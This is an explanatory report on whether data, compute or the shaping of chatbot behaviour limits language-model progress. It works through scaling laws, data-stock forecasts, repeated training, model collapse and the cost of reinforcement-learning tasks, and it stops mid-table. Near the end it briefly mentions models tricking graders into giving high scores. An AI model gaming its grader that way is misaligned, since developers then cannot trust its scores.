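# What limits chatbot progress: data, compute, or the engineering of human-like behaviour

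## The three explanations and what each predicts

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. A chatbot is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people rather than just continue their sentences. OpenAI made such chatbots famous when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. They have improved a great deal since then, but in bursts, and much faster at some kinds of work than at others.

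Researchers disagree about what limits chatbot progress. Some blame a shortage of data, others a shortage of computing power, and others the difficulty of making a model behave as people want when people keep revising what they want. These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters often mean different things by "progress". Seeing where they do conflict takes some knowledge of how developers make a chatbot.

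### From raw text to a chatbot

The developer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", which might become four tokens. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that experts wrote for governments.

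Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but works poorly as a chatbot. If a user asks it for the capital of Peru, it may continue with more quiz questions, because quiz questions on the web often appear in lists.

Everything after this point is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network, the reward model. People choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the aim as capturing "subjective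 attributes such as human preference". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to an equation or by running code.

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses one formula for both RLHF and RLVR. Both methods train the model to maximise the average of r(o), where o is the model's output and r is the score. They differ only in where r comes from. This difference matters a good deal for the dispute about bottlenecks, because a checking program can mark millions of answers cheaply and consistently, while a reward model imitates human taste and inherits its mistakes. Both methods still need people to supply the preferences or the reference answers.

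Developers can also increase inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. A reasoning model uses more of it because it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving its final answer.

Two chatbots can behave quite differently even though they share nearly all of their pretraining, as the open model family Olmo 3 shows. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how the developers built a shared base model at each of two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They then used different post-training to turn each base into Olmo 3 Instruct, which follows instructions directly, and Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length first.

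How much credit post-training deserves is disputed. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software, or harness, lets the model apply it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), writing that the various later methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If that is right, the base model limits what post-training can achieve. But the harnessing metaphor doesn't establish how high that limit is, and nobody can determine it by inspecting the base model.

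### Counting compute and scoring predictions

Laboratories count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four.

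A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 600 billion FLOP to learn from one token, and about 2.4 trillion to learn from the four tokens in "I really like chocolate". Ten trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Answering a question skips the correction step and uses roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A reasoning model that writes 9,900 tokens of working before a 100-token answer therefore uses about a hundred times as much compute as the same model answering straight away.

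The standard score for pretraining is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the score is the average penalty.

Suppose a model has read "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.05. After "I really" it gives "like" 0.2, and after "I really like" it gives "chocolate" 0.01. The penalties are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average, 3.07, is the log-perplexity. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 21.5, as if the model were choosing each time among 21.5 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 would have a log-perplexity of 2.61.

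The number depends on how the developer splits the text into tokens. Suppose "chocolate" becomes two tokens, "choc" and "olate", and the first model gives "olate" a probability of 1 after "choc". The same total penalty is then spread over four predictions instead of three, so the average drops from 3.07 to 2.30, although the model has not improved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz gives this dependence on tokens and test text as one reason why scores from different model families are hard to compare. Mowshowitz also objects that log-perplexity covers only pretraining, and so misses "at least half the picture".

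### What makes something a bottleneck

In this report, "bottleneck" means the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would raise capability most. This is stricter than the common use of the word for anything in short supply.

In a toy example, a developer has 3 units of compute and 10 units of data. If capability equals the smaller of the two, it is 3. Doubling the data leaves it at 3, while doubling the compute raises it to 6. Quadrupling the compute raises it only to 10, because data then becomes the bottleneck. If capability is instead the product of the two inputs, it starts at 30, and doubling either one raises it to 60. More of either input always helps, so neither is a bottleneck, and the developer should buy more of whichever is cheaper to double.

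Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input alone rises by one per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to AI. In the smaller-of-two case, compute has an elasticity of 1 and data has an elasticity of 0. In the product case, both have an elasticity of 1. The real values can lie in between. If capability were the square root of compute times the tenth root of data, doubling compute would raise it by 41 per cent and doubling data by 7 per cent, so compute would be the bottleneck even though more data would still help.

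Cunningham and colleagues say that whether an input can become a hard limit depends on how complementary the inputs are, meaning how much each depends on the others. At the extreme, the elasticity of substitution is zero. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the economists' term for this, perfect complements. It is the same as the earlier case, where the smaller of two inputs limits output.

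The condition "with the others held fixed" is hard to meet for data and compute. Since C ≈ 6ND, doubling the training text for a model of a given size, with all of it read once, also doubles the compute. Adding text at fixed compute means training a smaller model, while adding compute with the same text means training a larger model or reading the text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for each of model size, training text and compute, but only for cases where the other two are not the bottleneck.

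### Data, compute or behaviour

According to the data explanation, models have grown faster than the supply of good text. Web pages are plentiful, but many are duplicates or junk, and people write only a limited amount that is new and useful for training. Architecture and Governance's *Large Language Models Are Still Getting Stronger, but Researchers Face New Bottlenecks*, which summarises a review in the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science*, lists this shortage first. Developers can have models write synthetic text to make up for it, but repeated training on such text, without fresh information or outside checking, may leave models no better or make them worse. There may also be a shortage of the expert work used in post-training, such as worked solutions and graded answers, which costs far more per token than web text.

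The compute explanation holds that there is enough data but too little computing power to learn from it. The underlying shortage could be of chips, electricity or money. Laboratories need compute for final training runs, for experiments to find out which methods work, and for answering users, and a shortage for any of these uses could slow progress.

According to the behaviour explanation, more text and more chips would not solve the main problem, which is to produce conduct that people accept when nobody can specify that conduct in advance. Training for it may also reduce some of a model's capabilities, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Some critics go further and argue that human dialogue cannot be modelled at all. Supporters of the milder claim conflate several ideas that need different evidence.

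One explanation is that chatbots are not human-like enough, and fall short as long as people can tell them from a person in conversation. Another is that they lag on work that only people can judge, such as a strategy memo or advice to someone in grief, because no program can grade the result. The last is that norms, the standards by which people judge an answer acceptable, helpful or polite, change over time. An assistant that refuses every medical question may look prudent one year and useless the next, even if the model has not changed.

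A chatbot could do well on one of these and badly on another. It might pass for a person but behave obnoxiously, or give excellent advice in a way no human adviser would. So evidence that chatbots fool people in conversation is relevant to human-likeness but barely relevant to the claim about norms.

The claim about work that only people can judge also overlaps with the data explanation. Cunningham and colleagues consider a future in which AI advances quickly on easily verified tasks, such as optimising algorithms, coding and much of mathematics, but lags in other practical areas, and they suggest a shortage of data as the cause. A supporter of the behaviour explanation would expect the same pattern. The two explanations differ on whether a laboratory could close the gap by paying for enough expert judgements. If it could, the problem was a lack of data. More judgements will not help if the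 experts disagree with one another or change their minds by the time training ends.

### Three ways to measure progress

Much of the disagreement comes from people using different measures of progress. Pretraining loss is precise and hard to influence with superficial polish, but it measures the base model, not how rude or charming the finished chatbot is. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence against the behaviour explanation.

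Benchmark scores record how many questions or tasks in a fixed set the finished system gets right. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores reflect the effects of post-training, especially reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to reward in training. A model's score can overstate its ability if it saw the questions during training, and scores are weak evidence of how well a model does work that has no answer key.

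The last measure is user preference, meaning which of two answers people choose, how they rate a conversation, and whether they come back. It is the only measure here that responds directly to changing norms. It also rewards a model for telling people what they like to hear, so a model can score higher without becoming more competent.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation, in a fairly pure form, predicts will happen if one thing changes and everything else stays the same.

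| Change | Data explanation | Compute explanation | Behaviour explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips double, with no new text | Pretraining loss falls only a little; benchmark gains are small | Loss falls and benchmark scores rise clearly | Loss and benchmarks may improve; user preference hardly moves |
| Fresh human text runs out while chips keep growing | Loss levels off, and benchmark scores follow | Progress goes on, as laboratories spend chips on repeated reading, synthetic text, RLVR and longer reasoning | Users notice little; the scarce thing is a reliable judgement of conduct |
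| Post-training improves on a fixed base model | Benchmark scores rise, then stall at what the base model has learned, unless new expert examples come in | Benchmark scores rise roughly as far as the compute spent on reinforcement learning and inference allows | User preference rises strongly while the base model's loss stays exactly where it was |
| Norms change | No effect on loss; a modest set of new examples repairs the damage | No effect on loss; retraining repairs it, at a price in chips | Preference for an unchanged model falls, and the developer must redo work already finished |

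The predictions of the data and compute explanations differ most clearly when computing power doubles or text runs out. Better post-training is a weaker test because it uses computing power and expert labour as well as ingenuity. We can tell which explanation a better chatbot supports only if we know what resources the developer used to improve it. A change in norms makes a model worse without altering it. The data and compute explanations can treat keeping up with norms as maintenance. The behaviour explanation's riskiest prediction, which the other two don't share, is that this work will grow enough to set the pace of progress.

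Laboratories almost never run these experiments cleanly. A new model usually arrives with more chips, different text and revised post-training all at once.

Progress also comes from better algorithms, which are a rival explanation to all of the above. Bengio and colleagues list algorithmic advances beside compute and data as a driver of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the earlier example, efficiency doubles, and the laboratory can train the same model with half the chips. From outside, this looks the same as buying more chips. Other methods let a model learn more from the same text, which looks like finding more data.

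If ideas are the bottleneck, capability should be able to jump without more chips or text. But researchers find ideas partly by running experiments on chips, so a shortage of compute can look like a shortage of ideas. The behaviour explanation also overlaps with the ideas explanation, because RLHF was itself a new algorithm, and a better way of learning what people want would be another.

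## Scaling laws: what more data or more compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and use it to plan a large run that they can afford only once. The laws are relevant to the dispute over bottlenecks because they express the benefits of more text and more compute in the same unit, loss.

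### The law and its constants

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Much of the industry similarly favored larger models over more text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

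Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. Part of the disagreement with Kaplan's team came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run. When they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still too high for a run of that length, so training on modest amounts of text looked less effective than it is. Most of their models were also much smaller than those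 in the 2022 study.

Hoffmann's law is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the predicted loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is not fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

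The team tested the law by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. The gap is large, though some of it may come from other differences in training details.

The advice has held up better than the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours and positions of points in a published chart and fitted the law again, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Hoffmann's paper also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by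 about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The original constants, as published, imply about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which matches Chinchilla's own ratio and the recommendations of Hoffmann's two other methods.

### A worked example

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the published constants, 70 billion raised to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and dividing 406.4 by 4,870 gives a parameter term of 0.083. For the data term, 1.4 trillion raised to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, which gives 0.163. The table shows the same calculation with the new constants, and then with each input multiplied by ten.

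| | Published constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Fall in loss with ten times the parameters | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Fall in loss with ten times the tokens | 0.078 | 0.043 |

Falls this small can accompany sizeable gains on benchmarks. A fall of 0.045 means that the model gives the right next token about 4.6 per cent more probability on average. By the re-estimated law, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.026 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

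Whether data or model size looks like the greater limit depends on the constants used. With the published ones, the data term is twice the parameter term, so text looks like the greater shortage. The blogger Dynomight, in *First principles on AI scaling*, used them to attribute more than 80 per cent of the reducible error in GPT-3, Gopher and Google's PaLM to limited data. The new constants lower Gopher's share to about 72 per cent, so the conclusion about that generation still holds. For Chinchilla, though, the two terms are nearly equal. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, got a similar result from a separate fit on a different body of web text, with each term about 0.077. The third decimal place is unreliable, since the standard error on B alone is more than half its value.

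### When compute binds and when data binds

Training on ten times the tokens also takes ten times the compute, so the last row of the table doesn't show the effect of more text alone. To find the bottleneck, we have to vary either data or compute while holding the other fixed.

Under the re-estimated constants, compute is the bottleneck for a developer starting from Chinchilla. With ten times the compute and no new text, the developer can train a model with 700 billion parameters, and loss falls by 0.045. With ten times the text and no new compute, the developer can train on all of that text only by shrinking the model to 7 billion parameters, which raises loss by 0.057. It would be better to leave the extra text unused.

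The next table shows the effect of increasing compute while the stock of text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens. In the last column, compute stays fixed instead, and the developer uses fresh text to train a smaller model for longer.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Model size | Fall in loss from another tenfold rise in compute | Fall in loss from unlimited fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 0.045 | about 0 |
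| 10× | 700 billion | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 100× | 7 trillion | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| 1,000× | 70 trillion | 0.004 | 0.037 |

Data becomes the bottleneck somewhere between ten and a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. Even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.89 with this much text. Whether data or compute limits a laboratory therefore depends on how much compute it has relative to its stock of text.

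In practice, laboratories use up text faster than this. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for achieving the lowest loss on a given training budget. Developers who expect heavy use prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put current ratios as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 140 trillion tokens.

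The bottom rows also rely on the law where it is least accurate. Because the law adds the two penalties, it implies that extra parameters help equally whatever the amount of text. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that, by this logic, growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters would lower the loss by the same amount even if the training set were a single token. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two sets of runs, 538 configurations in all. The law was accurate where model size and the amount of text were balanced, but was off by several per cent where they were most unbalanced. Increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the law's separate terms allow. The gains from compute alone in the bottom rows are therefore probably even smaller than the law predicts.

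### Reading the same text again

All of this assumes that the model trains on each token once. A laboratory short of text can train the model on the same text again, and each complete pass through the text is called an epoch. Repetition is the simplest way to substitute compute for data.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. Their largest model made four passes over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. To describe how the benefit fades, they replaced D in Hoffmann's law with an effective amount of data:

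D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates that training on repeated text is worth as much as training on U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)) unique tokens. U is the number of unique tokens in the text, R is the number of repeats (one less than the number of epochs), and R* is a constant estimated at about 15.4. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original text, sixteen are worth 10.6 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4 times. A similar formula for oversized models shows that surplus parameters lose their value sooner than repeated tokens do, so a developer with spare compute should raise the number of epochs somewhat faster than the model's size.

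Code can also supplement limited text data. In tests with 4.2-billion-parameter models, the team replaced up to half the training text with Python code and saw no decline on 19 natural-language tasks. They suggest that doubling the data with code and then training on all of it four times should be as good as having eight times as much unique data.

Their formula is known to be flawed because it does not allow for repeated data making a model worse. In some of their runs, loss began to rise again after many epochs because the model was overfitting, which means it was memorising its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. They left most such runs out of the fit.

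Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition without assuming a formula of this kind. Their main set of models had 23 million to 361 million parameters and made up to 16 passes over the data. A token on the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. Muennighoff's formula gives a higher value, 0.64 of a fresh token for the average repeat after sixteen passes.

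Larger models do best with fewer repetitions when the stock of text is fixed. In a separate series on 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Chai and Xiong also calculated the best use of compute for a stock of 500 million tokens. Loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and more compute than that made the model worse, however they divided it between size and repetition.

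### Unlimited compute, limited text

That turning point depends on the training method, which Chai and Xiong kept the same throughout. Kim and colleagues asked how well a laboratory could do with unlimited compute and the freedom to change the method too. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard method and the number of epochs tuned for each model size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, and the best achievable loss was about 3.75.

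They then increased weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss now fell steadily as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the best models made 8 to 16 passes over the text. Extrapolating the curve to an infinitely large model gave a loss of 3.43. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. With infinitely many infinitely large models, the projected loss was 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The standard method already repeats its text, so this gain is in addition to any gain from repetition.

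A finite ensemble keeps much of the gain of an infinite one. Averaging five models of 1.4 billion parameters each was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as the team's rule of thumb implies, the five together used about 10,000 times the compute of one model of Chinchilla's proportions making a single pass over the same text. So compute can replace data, but it takes a great deal of compute. The resulting system need not take much compute to run, however. The team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, trained one new model of that size on this text together with the original, and kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

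In the same work, Kim and colleagues report a more striking 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but this figure needs some discounting. They continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens used another group's original training settings, while the ensemble used improved ones. Better settings and repeated passes over the data had already raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent.

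In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for gains beyond those from strong weight decay. Their models had 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, with the number of epochs tuned for each combination. At each step the model predicted the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with some tokens blanked out at random, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising exact wording. On 100 million tokens, the average improvement in loss grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to about 0.03 for the largest, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The team estimates that the technique helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much unique text.

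The experiments gave more evidence against simply adding the two penalties. Hoffmann's form predicts that the penalty for having less text is the same for every model size, but in these experiments it was greater for larger models, as the data explanation would predict.

The experiments suggest that a laboratory can stretch its text roughly fourfold by repeating it, with little drop in quality, and several times further if it has enormous amounts of compute to spare. The amount of text still limits performance. Kim and colleagues projected a loss of 3.17 for 200 million tokens even with infinite compute, whereas their curves for unlimited text level off at about 1.9. They tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the same proportional gains at larger scales, but that extrapolates across several orders of magnitude.

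### What loss leaves out

A post on the blog AI Snake Oil, from the period of GPT-4o and Llama 3, argues that people misread scaling laws as laws of capability. The laws predict only how well a model guesses the next token, which the post calls "more or less irrelevant to end users". People care about what a model can do, and no comparable law predicts which abilities will appear at the next scale, so steady improvement at guessing the next token doesn't guarantee a steady gain in new skills.

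One reply is that lower loss has come with greater ability wherever researchers could compare the two cleanly. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by loss alone and ran general benchmarks only at the end. Models with lower loss also made fewer mistakes on questions about science and everyday physics, and the best ensemble beat the best model from the standard method by about 9 per cent on average. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Dynomight expected lower loss to bring more capable models, at least in the short term, but had only three comparable models for drawing a curve linking loss to benchmark scores, and warned readers not to trust it.

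The reply holds for averages but much less well for particular skills. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 per cent to Gopher's 37. Xu's largest model improved on six of eight benchmark measures, and by far the biggest gain was ten points on a test of yes-or-no questions. The original model had scored 45 per cent on that test, and much of the gain only brought the score up to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

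Loss is an even poorer guide to whether a model will be polite or truthful. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages each from Chinchilla and Gopher, without any prompt, and scored them with an automatic detector of insults, threats and similar language. The average toxicity score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, practically no difference, although Chinchilla was clearly better at predicting text. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Chinchilla scored 66.7 per cent with ten example questions in the prompt, against 43.7 per cent for Gopher. Better prediction improved truthfulness but not toxicity, and the developers could not have predicted that difference from the scaling formula.

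## How much text, expert work, chips and power are left

Scaling laws estimate how much a model would improve with more text or chips, but not how much of either a laboratory can still get. Several groups have tried to count the remaining supplies. A finite supply may not hold anyone back for decades, so these counts mean little until compared with growth in use and, where possible, prices.

### The stock of public text

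The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), which they revised heavily in 2024. The revised version starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so these central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

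The team judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after duplicates are removed, is worth training on. Training on the remaining text repeatedly multiplies its effective size by three to five. For instance, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives 306 trillion. The shorter online version, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, puts this "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

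Training datasets had grown 2.4 times a year, and the largest held about 10 trillion tokens. The team averaged this trend with a second projection, based on expected growth in compute and 20 tokens per parameter. The stock of text grows by at most 10 per cent a year. On these projections, a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter, the date moves to 2027, and with a hundred times as many it would have been 2025.

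Demand for text multiplies every year, so even a large new source would not last long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social platforms would raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens but delay running out by only a year and a half. Hiring people to write is worse value, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

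The 2022 version of the forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, which didn't happen. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that roughly half of good training text had to come from curated sources such as books and papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, and that models can usefully train on the same text several times. Bengio and colleagues still gave a figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless much of the corpus was repeated or machine-written.

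The revised date may also prove too early. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that datasets were growing 2.7 times a year and said that public text could plausibly run out before 2027. But Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model in 2026, which is growth of about 1.5 times a year. At 2.7 times a year, Llama's figure would have grown past 80 trillion by now. At the slower rate, datasets would take another five or six years to reach 300 trillion.

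Data from two developers is weak evidence, and the leading American laboratories mostly keep their dataset sizes secret. Slower growth could also mean either that developers found better uses for their money than more text, or that they struggled to find text worth adding.

Progress would continue for a time after text ran out. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could keep making its models larger, and gain as much as it would from up to 100 times more compute with ample text. After that, the gains level off.

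### Synthetic text and model collapse

Models can generate plenty of text. OpenAI's systems reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, a rate of 36.5 trillion a year. It is unclear whether new models can learn from this text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance when developers train successive generations of models on increasing amounts of AI-generated data.

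For example, suppose a statistician fits a bell curve to 100 measurements, draws 100 new points from the fitted curve, throws away the originals and fits again. Small samples tend to miss the extremes, so with the standard maximum-likelihood formula the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent each round. After 100 rounds it is 37 per cent of its original value. The equivalent in text would be losing rare facts and unusual phrasing.

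*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in the bell-curve case if each generation's output fully replaces the real data. Larger samples only delay it, but keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that in linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship, the error grows without limit with replacement, but collapse almost surely does not occur if each new model trains on all the data collected so far. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) derives a limit on the model-written share of each new batch, below which the estimates still converge on the truth. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir showing that keeping the old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

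Laboratories have no reason to delete the old web each time they train a model, so the results from replacing old text describe a practice nobody needs to follow. The reassuring results come from equally simple settings, and neither kind proves much about large language models.

Avoiding collapse is also a low standard. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter one, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A laboratory's models could keep improving with synthetic data and still fail this stricter test. Each synthetic token would then be worth less than a human one, and human text would still be scarce.

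Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its reasoning model R1. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method, in which a model uses extra compute to search for better answers than it would give straight away, and the next model trains on the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way. If the method works widely, a laboratory can use more compute to make up for a shortage of data.

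It needs some way to recognise the better answer, though. Bengio and colleagues see a risk of collapse in creative writing, strategic planning and other work where checking is hard or impossible, and laboratories still depend on people in these areas.

### Expert-written tasks and training environments

Much of this human work now goes into reinforcement learning environments. An environment is software in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository. Each task has an instruction and a grader that scores the model's attempt. Nobody has a count of environments or tasks comparable to the estimates for web text, but prices are available.

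In early 2026, Barber and Denain reported in Epoch AI's newsletter on interviews with 18 people who build or buy environments. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple replica of a website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five.

For comparison, Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that the computing for one task costs $480, assuming a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Reusing the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize is a vendor with an interest in expensive tasks, and a laboratory probably pays less than $15 to generate a million tokens on its own chips. Still, the estimate suggests that a good task can cost about as much as the computing spent on it.

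Each improvement in a model also uses up some of the supply of training tasks. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, so buyers want tasks it solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and may discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70 per cent.

Barber and Denain call creating tasks "a key bottleneck". Their interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that it is harder to manage them, to make sure they aren't using chatbots to do the work, and to build graders that a model cannot trick into giving a high score. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling the "number one bottleneck". The interviewees sell the product or depend on it, so they may exaggerate. But their complaint supports part of the behaviour explanation, because the shortage they describe is of reliable judgement of answers.

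### When training runs outgrow the supply of chips

The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, according to a finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dated 29 October 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. The table adds Epoch AI's figures for the computing capacity and power of the largest single data centre, with the power figures taken from its *AI data centers*.

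| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in frontier training runs | 5× | 5 months |
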